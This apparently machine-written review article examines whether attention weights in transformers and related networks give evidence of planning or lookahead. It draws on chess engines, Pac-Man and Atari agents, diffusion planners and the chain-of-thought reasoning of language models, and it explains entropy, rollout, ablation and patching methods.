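# Whether attention patterns in transformers show planning or lookahead

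## What attention weights are, and what would count as planning

A transformer is a neural network that processes a list of items, such as the words of a text or the squares of a chessboard, and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. For each item, the network computes attention weights, a set of shares that determine how much information the item takes from each of the others. Many researchers have drawn these weights as tables or heat maps to try to work out how a model arrives at its output. Some have used them to study whether a model plans, meaning that when it writes a sentence or picks a chess move, it represents what may come later and chooses its present step accordingly.

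*Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) examines a small language model that continues written records of chess games. Three attention units in the model's last layer spread their weights over the record in no clear pattern. The paper concludes that the last five layers "likely play a role in long-term strategy", though their function "remains inconclusive". The spread may mean that the model is evaluating the game as a whole, including distant consequences, or that no single move in the record mattered much to what those units compute. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how a network computes attention weights and what it would have to do to count as planning.

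### How a head computes its weights

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position. A chess network can instead use one position per square. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. That network has 64 positions, one for each square of the board.

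At every position the network keeps a vector, or list of numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token or of the square's contents, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers exchange information, but which does no processing itself. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a small network that works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. In the usual shorthand, L12H12 is head 12 of layer 12. Leela's network has 15 layers of 24 heads, and each head has a 64-by-64 table of attention weights, for a total of about 1.5 million weights for a single board.

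Within one head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three new vectors. The query encodes what kind of information the position should take in, the key encodes what kind the position has to offer, and the value is the information that the head will actually move. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with every position's key, which gives one score per pair, and divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the weights of one position lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Last, it adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

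Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the softmax from saturating. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) derives this factor by assuming that the components of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product then has variance d, so when d is large, the unscaled scores would be large too, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

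Suppose a position can attend to four positions, and its scaled scores are 4.575, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 97, 1, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The head's output for that position is then almost a copy of the first value vector, with small contributions from the other three.

A map of attention weights shows only which positions a head takes information from. Elhage and colleagues point out that this choice is completely separable from what information the head takes and how it writes the result into the residual stream. Two heads with identical maps can therefore move entirely different information, and a position with a large weight but a very short value vector contributes almost nothing. By a late layer, the vector at the fifth token also contains information that earlier heads brought in from other positions, so a head that puts a large weight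 on the fifth token may not retrieve anything about the fifth token itself.

### Diffuse attention and abstract attention

Attention entropy measures how widely a position spreads its weights. For weights a₁ to aₙ it is

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

The unit is the nat when, as here, the logarithm is the natural one. H is 0 when one position takes everything, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n positions take equal shares. Dividing by that maximum gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. For four positions:

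| Weights | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |

Raw entropy depends on the number of positions. Uniform attention over Leela's 64 squares has an entropy of 4.16 nats, three times the value for four positions, although attention is spread equally in both cases. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), on models of protein sequences, therefore normalises entropy to compare sequences of different lengths, and *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does the same for image patches. However, normalising makes the same behaviour look more concentrated on a longer input. An even split between two positions scores 0.50 when there are four to choose from and 0.17 when there are 64.

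The order of averaging also matters. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages the weights of all heads in a layer and then takes the entropy, while the study of image patches takes the entropy at each position of each head and then averages. If two heads each put all their weight on a single position, but not the same one, each has entropy 0. Their averaged weights are 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the average alone makes the layer's attention look spread out. Averaging one head's map over many inputs can have the same effect.

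Diffuse (or "dispersed") attention is attention with high entropy. Entropy doesn't depend on which positions receive the weight, so swapping the weights of any two positions leaves it unchanged. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that low entropy neither identifies the attended content nor implies better performance, and high entropy is no more informative about either. Entropy also doesn't change consistently with depth. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* reports that later layers often have higher entropy than early ones, but entropy fell with depth in several of the selected cases in the abstract reasoning study.

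Attention is abstract when its map follows no simple rule of position or structure that a reader can state. Many heads do follow such a rule. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that most heads in its chess networks represent the movement of one kind of piece, so a knight head gives its weight to the squares a knight's move away. Abstract attention is different from diffuse attention. A head that weights all positions equally is as diffuse as possible but follows a simple rule. A head that puts 0.97 of its weight on a single square is concentrated, but it is also abstract if that square changes from board to board for no reason anyone can name. In practice, the two properties tend to go together because heads with simple positional rules usually have lower entropy than the rest, as *Induction Meets Biology* notes for protein models. Whether a map counts as abstract also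 depends partly on the reader, since it stops being abstract once somebody finds the rule.

### Heuristic, lookahead and search

A heuristic maps features of the present situation to a choice without representing any future step. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to play them from their geometry alone, without representing the capture that follows.

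Lookahead means representing a possible future step and using that representation to choose the present one. In one of the chess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn must take it. White's rook then checkmates on h4. A network that plays the knight move because it has represented the rook on h4 is looking ahead. Another network might play the same move using a heuristic, because giving up a knight near a king tended to win in similar positions in its training games. Their moves alone don't show which network is looking ahead.

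Search is lookahead that compares two or more possible futures, such as a line that begins with the knight move and a line that begins with a quiet rook move. Jenner and colleagues state that they did not test for search. In the complete Leela engine, a separate program searches through lines of play and calls the network along the way, but the question here is what the network does by itself, in one pass from board to move. "Planning" here covers both lookahead and search.

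Planning in language needs a more careful definition, because so much of a text is predictable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a word that causes it to produce that word later, and the same representation must also cause it to produce a context that suits the word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans would have a representation of "accountant" that leads it to write "an" rather than "a". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a model may well represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so this example doesn't meet the second condition. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires that the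 representation of a future word influence the words before it.

Ma and Rui (2026) use a looser criterion in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of rhyming couplets. They call a location in the model a causally active planning site if replacing the internal values there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme. This criterion sets no condition on the words leading up to the rhyme, so a model could meet it and still fail Hanna and Ameisen's second condition. Lookahead as defined above also requires that second condition, because the future step has to affect the present one.

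### Where a network could hold a future step

A language model generates one token at a time. At each position, a causal mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly 0. The output at each position therefore depends only on the tokens up to and including that position.

No attention weight in such a model can therefore point at a future token. If the model looks ahead, the vector at some present or past position must contain a representation of a token that does not exist yet, and later computation must use it. In the accountant example, the vector at "is" could already represent "accountant". An attention map would show at most a weight on "is", which could have many other causes. Long-range weights go to text the model has already received or written, including any plan it has written out. The chess model of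 Davis and Sukthankar works under the same mask, so its diffuse late heads spread over moves that the players have already made.

Leela's network has no mask, so any of the 64 squares can draw on any other. Its input is only the current board, but future moves will land on those squares. The network computes its final score for a move from the vectors at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, so Jenner and colleagues supposed that it might also store later moves of a line at their squares. In the puzzle, the vector at h4 could represent the rook's arrival there two moves later. If g6 attends to h4, the attention weight could then carry information from a later move to an earlier one. An attention weight in this kind of network can therefore relate to a future step, which a weight in a language model cannot do directly. But the weight might equally reflect something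 about h4 in the current position, and the attention map alone is not enough to tell which.

### Presence and use

Ma and Rui distinguish evidence that information is present in a network from evidence that the network uses it. Two of the four methods that recur in this field provide evidence of presence, and the other two provide evidence of use.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact, such as an upcoming rhyme word, from a model's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the fact is present in a form the classifier can extract, but the model may not use it. Success also does not show planning, even in a weak sense. Hanna and Ameisen observe, for example, that a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

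The logit lens passes the values at an intermediate layer directly through the model's own output stage, skipping the remaining layers, to see what the model would answer at that depth. It needs no extra classifier. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) adapted the technique to Leela's network. The logit lens also shows only that information is present. If a move ranks first at layer 8, it can be read out there, but this doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

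Ablation removes a component, or a single attention weight, and measures how the output changes. For example, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) subtracts one head's output at a time and records the change in a move's raw score. A large change shows that the network was using the component, but not what the component represents. A small change is harder to interpret because some networks contain backup heads that take over when another head fails, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains.

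Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one the model computes on a different input. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" but inserts, at one place, the value from "The Louvre is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the model uses the information about the landmark stored there. Patching is more specific than ablation because the two inputs differ in only one chosen respect, but it cannot identify the parts of the model that process what the inputs share. Both prompts call for a location, so patching between them cannot reveal which parts of the model represent that the answer should be a location. To test for lookahead, a researcher therefore needs two inputs that differ in the future step that matters.

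## Attention maps of game-playing models read as signs of planning

Several studies of game-playing networks have inferred planning mainly from maps of attention weights, usually with a few example positions and sometimes with further checks. These studies did not compare inputs that differ in a future step.

### A chess model trained on game records

The model that Davis and Sukthankar analyzed has the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It was trained only to predict the next token in records of human games. These records write each move as two squares, with one token per square, so "b1c3" takes a knight from b1 to c3. Of the moves the model predicts, 97.7% are legal. Davis and Sukthankar point out that it "does not play to win": it plays stronger moves when continuing a strong game than when continuing a weak one. Because human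 players plan, the model might still benefit from representing what they are aiming at.

Davis and Sukthankar ran the model on 1,000 games from the website Lichess, each cut to its first 20 tokens, which is five moves by each player. They averaged each head's map over the 1,000 games and sorted the resulting 20-by-20 tables by eye. Four patterns came up most often:

| Pattern | Where the head puts its weight | Heads |
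|---|---|---|
| Checkers | On earlier start squares when the model picks a start square, and on earlier destinations when it picks a destination | 3 |
| Big checkers | On all the earlier moves of one player | 20 |
| Columns | Always on start squares, or always on destinations | 7 |
| Window pane | On one player's earlier destinations when the model picks that player's destination, and otherwise on all positions about equally | 7 |

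They also named a few rarer patterns and noted that many heads combine several. They called the three diffuse heads in the last layer, L12H1 to L12H3, "amorphous". Of the 37 heads in the table, 32 are in the first seven layers. Only five of the 60 heads in the last five layers show one of the four common patterns.

Davis and Sukthankar then applied the logit lens. By layer 9, its output already pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's final output, with a median cosine similarity of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. However, the move that the model finally ranks first typically emerged only in the last three layers. The late layers have few recognizable heads and change the output only a little, but they often determine which move ranks first.

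The study did not measure strategy, so the suggestion that the late layers serve long-term strategy is an inference by elimination. These layers might equally be choosing among plausible moves according to how often people play them. The data make the two explanations hard to tell apart because many players follow memorized openings in the first five moves of a game, which a model can predict well from frequency alone. Experiments on other chess networks have since tested more directly whether late layers evaluate the long term.

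Davis and Sukthankar take the diffuse maps of the amorphous heads to indicate that these heads are "likely highly state-dependent", meaning that their attention changes with the state of the game. The maps are averages, so they cannot establish this either.

### What averaging over games hides

At the last of the 20 positions, the causal mask lets a head attend to all 20. Suppose a head puts all its weight on one position in each game, and each position gets that weight in 50 of 1,000 games. The head's entropy is 0 in every game, but its averaged map gives each position a weight of 50/1,000, or 0.05, so the map is uniform and has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.00 nats. A second head that gives 0.05 to every position in every game has the same averaged map.

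Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, explain why this error always goes in the same direction. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. They therefore compute the entropy for each sample first and average afterwards. The gap between the two quantities has a meaning of its own:

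entropy of the averaged map = average entropy per game + variation between games

The last term, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 only if the head has the same map in every game. Three heads with identical averaged maps can differ completely in the other two terms (all values in nats):

| Attention in each game | Average entropy per game | Variation between games | Entropy of the averaged map |
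|---|---|---|---|
| All on one position, which changes from game to game | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Split evenly over four positions, which change from game to game | 1.39 | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| Split evenly over all 20 positions | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

Heads L12H1 to L12H3 resemble the first two rows if they depend on the game state, and their attention in a single game may then be concentrated even though it looks diffuse on average. If their attention is as diffuse in each game as it looks on average, they resemble the third row and hardly depend on the game.

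Averaging also hides the patterns of some heads more than others. In these records, start squares and destinations alternate, as do White and Black, always in the same order. A head whose attention depends only on this order has nearly the same map in every game, so averaging preserves its pattern. If a head instead attends to the previous move of the piece about to move, averaging blurs its pattern, because that move is at a different place in each record. The late layers may therefore show few patterns because more of their heads choose positions by content.

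Maps of single games would show which kind of head these three are. If the maps were sharp, one could look for what the heavily weighted moves have in common, such as a recent capture. That would yield a rule about moves already played. If the maps were spread out in every game, the heads might be summarizing the record, or attention might be spreading for arithmetical reasons unrelated to chess. The seven window-pane heads, all in earlier layers, also spread their weights evenly much of the time.

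A head can have sharply focused attention and still have little effect on a model's predictions. In the first layer of the network that Gupta and colleagues studied, two heads had equally concentrated attention on a simple arithmetic task, with a normalised entropy of 0.22. Ablating one changed the predictions about five times as much as ablating any head outside that layer, but ablating the other had almost no effect.

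### Broad heads in a stronger chess network

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* examines a network that learned to play well. Its largest version has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each and was trained on 500 million games the Leela engine played against itself. Like Leela's own network, it uses one token per square and no attention mask.

The attention maps of this network are "fairly static across positions". A head that represents knight moves keeps its pattern even after the last knight has left the board. For a square with a knight on it, the head's weights fall on the squares the knight could go to next, which could easily be misread as a list of candidate moves. Since the same weights appear when no knights are left, the map by itself is evidence only that the head encodes the board's geometry.

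A few heads attend broadly, but they also follow simple rules. From any square, L2H29 attends to all squares of the same colour. If it weights those squares equally, its entropy is nearly 3.5 nats out of a possible 4.16. L15H14, in the last layer, gives roughly equal weight to every square that holds an opposing piece. Its entropy is about 2.77 nats with 16 opposing pieces on the board and about 1.39 with four, so its attention narrows over the course of a game although the rule stays the same. Higher entropy in the opening therefore doesn't by itself show that the network considers more possibilities then.

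The paper suggests that L2H29 may provide information about how freely bishops can move, and that L15H14 may help to estimate the material difference or the stage of the game. These suggestions are untested, but they show that a diffuse head in a final layer can have a plausible function that involves only the present board. The paper does credit the network with long-term planning, based on its moves rather than its attention patterns. The network finds the right move for White at every turn of grandmaster Nigel Short's famous king march against Jan Timman, though a good heuristic could produce the same moves.

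A later study, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), qualifies the claim that the maps are static. In its networks, each attention score is the sum of the usual dot product of query and key and a bias for each pair of squares, which the network computes from a compressed summary of the board. The researchers used 30,000 positions from human games to compare the scores of the same head and square on different boards, and found a correlation of 0.770 for the bias and 0.230 for the dot product. The bias, which reflects geometry, is thus fairly stable, while the dot product, which reflects content, changes a great deal. Averaging over boards would therefore preserve the geometric part of attention and blur the rest. Even the bias adapts to the game, however. In head L14H11, it covers a wide range of piece movements early in the game and mainly king movements late in it.

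### Gaze and attention in Pac-Man

Some researchers have compared attention with the eye movements of an animal that may be planning. Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, recorded the gaze of two monkeys that played an adapted Pac-Man for juice. They trained a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer to predict which way a monkey would turn at the next junction. The network took a pair of game frames, from when Pac-Man was two tiles and one tile away from the junction, and divided the pair into 224 patches. An additional position that didn't correspond to any patch gathered information for the prediction. The network predicted 87.7% of the turns correctly.

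To obtain one map for the whole network, they used attention rollout, a method that combines the maps of successive layers. It has three steps:

1. For each layer, add up the maps of its heads to get a matrix A.
2. Replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. The identity stands for the information that stays at its own position in the residual stream.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers and read off the row of the position that makes the prediction.

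With two layers, the product is

0.25 (A₂A₁ + A₂ + A₁ + I)

The terms A₁ and A₂ count attention in each layer separately, and A₂A₁ counts indirect routes, in which information passes through an intermediate patch. Suppose each layer has one head, and the predicting position attends to a ghost's patch with weight 0.2 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. Pac-Man's patch attends to the ghost's patch with weight 0.4 in the first layer, and the predicting position attends to Pac-Man's patch with weight 0.5 in the second. If there are no other routes, the ghost's score is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.125. Rollout uses only attention weights, so it does not measure what information the heads move.

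Patches with higher rollout scores were closer to where the monkeys looked. Lin and colleagues ranked the patches by score and averaged the distance to the gaze for each rank across many game states. Rank and average distance had a correlation of 0.9995. The correlations for single states varied, but most were positive.

Lin and colleagues also showed 100 game states to ten people and asked them to mark the tiles most relevant to the next decision. The people largely agreed with one another, but the network's scores predicted the monkeys' gaze better than the people's choices did. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the network had learned from the monkeys' decisions.

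Lin and colleagues infer planning from selected scenes. In one, the monkey looked past the nearby branches at a distant ghost that it could catch for a reward, and the rollout map was also bright there. They write that the network's attention "captures this long-range planning". In another, the monkey looked back and forth between a ghost and some pellets near where Pac-Man reappears after dying. They interpret this as a plan to die on purpose to reach the pellets sooner, and the map again matched the gaze.

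Their own analysis of the network offers a simpler explanation of the maps. In the first layer, one head attends mostly to Pac-Man and the other to objects in proportion to the juice they bring. The second layer adds the relation between each object and Pac-Man. When Lin and colleagues removed the influence of the other objects on one another, the second layer's attention hardly changed. The indirect routes in the rollout also turned out to be negligible. They could therefore replace the whole calculation with a short formula, in which the attention on tile T is proportional to

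Σⱼ [Vⱼ + Mⱼ(p, T)]

The sum runs over the objects j on the tile. Vⱼ reflects the object's value, and Mⱼ(p, T) is a table entry that gives the average attention to such an object at T when Pac-Man is at p. The formula reproduces the rollout scores almost perfectly and matches the monkeys' gaze about as well.

Nothing in the formula represents a future step. The distant ghost is bright on the attention map because it is worth eight drops of juice and because ghosts at that distance and direction tended to matter in the training games. The table may summarize the results of the monkeys' planning, but looking up a stored value is a heuristic. The monkeys may well have planned. The network may also do more with the information than its attention shows, since the formula reproduces the attention but not the choice of turn. But the match between the attention map and the monkeys' gaze is not evidence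 that the network plans, because a rule without lookahead produces the same match.

### Atari agents that scan possible paths

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built attention into agents that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. These agents are not transformers. A convolutional network turns each frame into a grid of keys and values, and a recurrent network sends four queries to that grid, one per attention head. Each head therefore has one attention map per frame, which depends on the recurrent network's memory of earlier frames.

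In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, Mott and colleagues saw bright trails running from the player along the maze's corridors, which they describe as scanning "possible future trajectories". When a ghost appeared on one path, the agent produced or took another. Because the agent has a memory, it could in principle examine one corridor in one frame and another in the next, then compare them. A series of maps that moves from path to path is therefore more suggestive of planning than a single diffuse map.

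Mott and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses what it attends to:

- They pasted the image of an enemy fish into the game Seaquest at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish and fired at it.
- They set all weights below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero. Scores in four games stayed broadly similar, so the agents did not depend on the faint parts of the maps.
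- They blurred one small region of the screen at a time. In Ms. Pac-Man, blurring the area around the player mainly changed the choice of action, while blurring the paths further ahead mainly changed the agent's estimate of its future score.

These tests are evidence that the agent uses what it attends to. But a ghost in a corridor is visible in the present frame, and an agent can learn to avoid corridors that contain ghosts without representing its own later moves. The blurring result also weakens the case for lookahead, because the head that attended furthest ahead mainly influenced the estimate of the future score rather than the choice of action. In agents of this type, that estimate guides training, and a separate output selects the action.

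Spread-out attention had a more ordinary role in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. One head first attended to the general area of the ball, then narrowed to a line on its path, and the agent moved when the ball crossed that line. Mott and colleagues caution that their maps may not show everything involved in the agent's decisions.

### Maps of a network built to plan

In a diffusion planner, the transformer's positions represent future steps. The network refines random noise into a sequence of states that a robot could pass through. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to compare designs. Their best system generates several sequences, uses a second network to select the one with the highest expected reward, and computes the action that leads to the first step of that sequence.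 This is search as defined earlier, and we can see it from the design without an attention map.

Lu and colleagues used attention maps to measure how far apart the related steps of a plan are. For a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, first-layer attention favoured distant steps over near ones. It typically reached about six positions (24 time steps) when neighbouring steps of the plan were four time steps apart, and about 25 positions (25 time steps) when they were one time step apart. Because the reach stayed almost the same in simulated time, it is unlikely to be a by-product of the number of positions.

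Lu and colleagues inferred from the attention maps that long-term dependency is crucial in the task. The maps support only the narrower claim that the network relates steps about 25 time steps apart, because the researchers did not remove the long-range weights to see whether the plans got worse. They also tried replacing the transformer with a convolutional network, which processes mainly neighbouring steps, and the transformer scored higher on eight of nine tasks. The two networks differ in other ways too, and Lu and colleagues say that explaining the advantage will take further study.

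### From a map to an experiment

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers interpret saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that influence a network's output. They found that explanations based on these maps were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective. After testing claims about Atari agents, they recommended using the maps for exploration. The same advice suits attention maps, which researchers can use to form hypotheses about which component to alter and what effect to expect.

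According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Jenner and colleagues identified heads in Leela's network that attend from the target square of the first move in a line to the target square of the third. They then set that single attention weight to zero and measured how much the network's preference for the correct move fell.

Intervening on an attention head can also show whether it makes a move more or less likely, while an attention map can show only which squares the head attends to. Litman mentions an earlier ablation study of a small network that predicts human chess moves, which found that one head suppressed aimless knight moves.

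The first step for L12H1 to L12H3 would be to map their attention in single games. The next would be to ablate each head, both in positions where the best move depends on a later one and in positions where it does not. If the heads serve long-term strategy, ablating them should harm the model's play more in the first kind of position.

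## Attention statistics in the written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These can run to thousands of tokens, too many for anyone to inspect every head's attention map, so researchers have condensed the attention weights into a single number for each token or sentence. Some researchers interpret high values as marking the places where a model plans its reasoning.

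### How far attention reaches

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defined two such numbers and computed them for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on school-level word problems. After the model had written a solution, the researchers ran the whole text through it once more and recorded the attention weights. They sorted the heads by how far back each one attends on average, and called the 30% with the shortest reach local heads and the 30% with the longest reach global heads. They then averaged the attention maps within each group.

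Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) uses the map of the local heads. If aₜₛ is the weight that position t gives to position s, then

WAADₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ · min(t − s, W)

The cap W is 10 tokens. Suppose a position gives attention weights of 0.6 to the previous token, 0.3 to the one before that and 0.1 to a token 50 positions back. Its WAAD is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.2. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on the same three tokens, it would be 5.7. Because of the cap, a token 10 positions back counts as much as one 500 positions back. A high WAAD therefore means only that the local heads attend beyond the nearest tokens.

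Future attention influence (FAI) uses the map of the global heads. If bₜₛ is the weight that position t gives to position s in that map, then

FAIₛ = average of bₜₛ over later positions t

WAAD summarizes a row of an attention map, which shows where one position takes its information from. FAI summarizes a column, which shows how strongly later positions attend to one token. If three later positions attend to a token with weights of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.06, its FAI is the mean of those weights, 0.06.

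### The preplan-and-anchor pattern

WAAD follows a sawtooth pattern over the course of a solution. It stays low within a stock phrase such as "by the way", where each word depends mostly on its neighbours, and jumps when a new phrase begins. Li and colleagues call the token at such a peak a preplan token, because they think the model uses earlier context there to prepare its next step. They often found a peak in FAI at the same token or just after it. They call the token at the FAI peak an anchor, because later positions keep attending to it. Anchors tend to be definitions, intermediate results or decisions.

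In 70 solutions, 52.5% of the FAI peaks coincided with a WAAD peak or immediately followed one, compared with 36.9% when the researchers shuffled the peaks' positions. In Llama 3.1-8B, a model from another family, the figures were 40.2% and 30.0%. The two kinds of peak therefore occur together more often than chance, but almost half of the FAI peaks in the main experiment had no WAAD peak at or directly before them.

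Retrieval could produce the same pattern. In one of the problems, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, and the model first works out that Aaron has 25. To continue with "25 − 2", it needs the previous result and a number from the problem statement, so some heads have to attend to earlier tokens. The 25 also receives attention because a later step uses it. This does not require the model to represent a step it has not yet written. The researchers also computed FAI from the finished text, so a high value shows that later positions attended to a token, but the model may not have anticipated this when it wrote the token.

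Li and colleagues also tested whether anchors influence what follows. At a chosen position, they forced the model to write each of its most likely candidate tokens in turn and let it finish the solution each time. They compared the content words in each new continuation with those in the original using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. Similarity averaged 0.534 for changes at high-FAI tokens and 0.631 for changes at low-FAI tokens, and it was lower at the high-FAI tokens in 87% of trials. They conclude that FAI reflects something that "causally governs the model's planning and execution rhythm".

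The test is good evidence that these tokens matter to the rest of the solution. However, it changed words without changing the attention mechanism. If a model builds on its earlier results, changing an intermediate result will alter its later text, whether or not the model was planning when it wrote that result.

### Receiver heads and thought anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analyzed whole sentences from solutions that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 attention heads, wrote to ten difficult mathematics problems. They used one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences. Another language model sorted the sentences into eight kinds by function. "Plan generation" covers sentences like "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", and "active computation" covers calculations.

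To find heads that single out particular sentences, Bogdan and colleagues did the following for each head:

1. They averaged the weights between tokens to get one weight for each pair of sentences.
2. For each sentence, they averaged the weights it received from sentences at least four places later.
3. They computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values lie far above the rest.

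Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the average, divided by the square of the variance. If one sentence out of ten receives all the attention, the kurtosis is 8.1. If five of the ten share it equally and the others receive none, it is 1. Bogdan and colleagues call heads with high kurtosis receiver heads. They call sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning "thought anchors". Measuring attention through receiver heads is one of three methods they used to find these sentences.

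The same heads tend to act as receivers across problems. Heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads. The correlation was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

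Receiver heads gave the most attention to sentences that state plans, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to calculations. Planning sentences here go with concentrated attention, the opposite of what we would expect if diffuse maps were a sign of planning. But kurtosis describes the columns of an attention map and entropy describes its rows, so a head that puts all its weight on one sentence at every step, but a different sentence each time, has an entropy near 0 and may have low kurtosis. Receiver heads also show only how later sentences use a plan, not what the model attended to while writing it.

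Bogdan and colleagues then ablated receiver heads and, for comparison, other heads from the same layers. The intact model solved 64.1% of the test problems.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 of 1,920 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 of 1,920 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 128 heads ablated, accuracy did not differ significantly from the intact model's in either condition. The gap between conditions was small relative to the uncertainty of the estimates at 256 heads and statistically significant at 512 (p = 0.02), but by then the model had lost more than a quarter of its heads and performed badly in both conditions. The result suggests that receiver heads contribute more to correct answers than comparable heads do. They could do so by passing on plans or any other information that later steps often need.

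A separate experiment that did not use attention weights provides better evidence that planning sentences matter. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and they compared the final answers. Sentences that state plans or express doubt changed the answers more than calculations or recalled facts did. Receiver-head attention only weakly predicted a sentence's effect on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22, although the correlation was positive in 18 of 20 solutions.

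Bogdan and colleagues note that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, which may explain some of what these heads pick out. Later sentences compete with more predecessors for a fixed total of attention, but they are also closer to the sentences that follow them. The researchers ran exploratory checks and saw no reason to think that this invalidated their findings.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, later used the same kind of score to remove influential sentences from published reasoning, to make it harder for others to train copies of a model on it. They had a reasoning model and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, process the same solutions, and ranked the sentences by the attention each model gave them through its own receiver heads. On mathematics problems, the two rankings correlated at 0.70 before the smaller model had been trained on any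 of the larger model's reasoning, and at 0.78 afterwards. A model that did not write the text therefore gives high scores to much the same sentences, perhaps because of their wording or position, so the score is a poor indicator of what the original model was computing when it wrote them. Hartman and colleagues treat a sentence's influence as distinct from its role, and use a separate classification to decide which sentences are plans.

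### Tokens with concentrated or diffuse attention

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* ranks the tokens in each Qwen3-8B-Base response by normalised attention entropy, labelling the lowest 20% "anchors" and the highest 20% "explorers". Anchors in this sense concentrate their own attention on a few earlier positions. Li and colleagues use the same word for tokens that receive a lot of attention from later positions, so a token can be an anchor under one definition but not the other.

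Explorers take in information from many positions, and the study suggests that they combine several intermediate results or check that distant steps agree. This is the closest the study comes to the idea that diffuse attention reflects broad deliberation. But it averages attention over heads first, so some explorers may just have sharply focused heads that attend to different positions.

The words in each group do not fit the idea well either. When the researchers split tokens at the median attention entropy, "First", "Then", "Maybe" and "Wait" fell mostly in the low-entropy group. These words often open a plan or a change of course, and the model's prediction of which word to write was uncertain there even though its attention was concentrated. The high-entropy group contained many fragments of formulas, such as "frac", "sqrt" and "theta", and some connecting words, such as "However".

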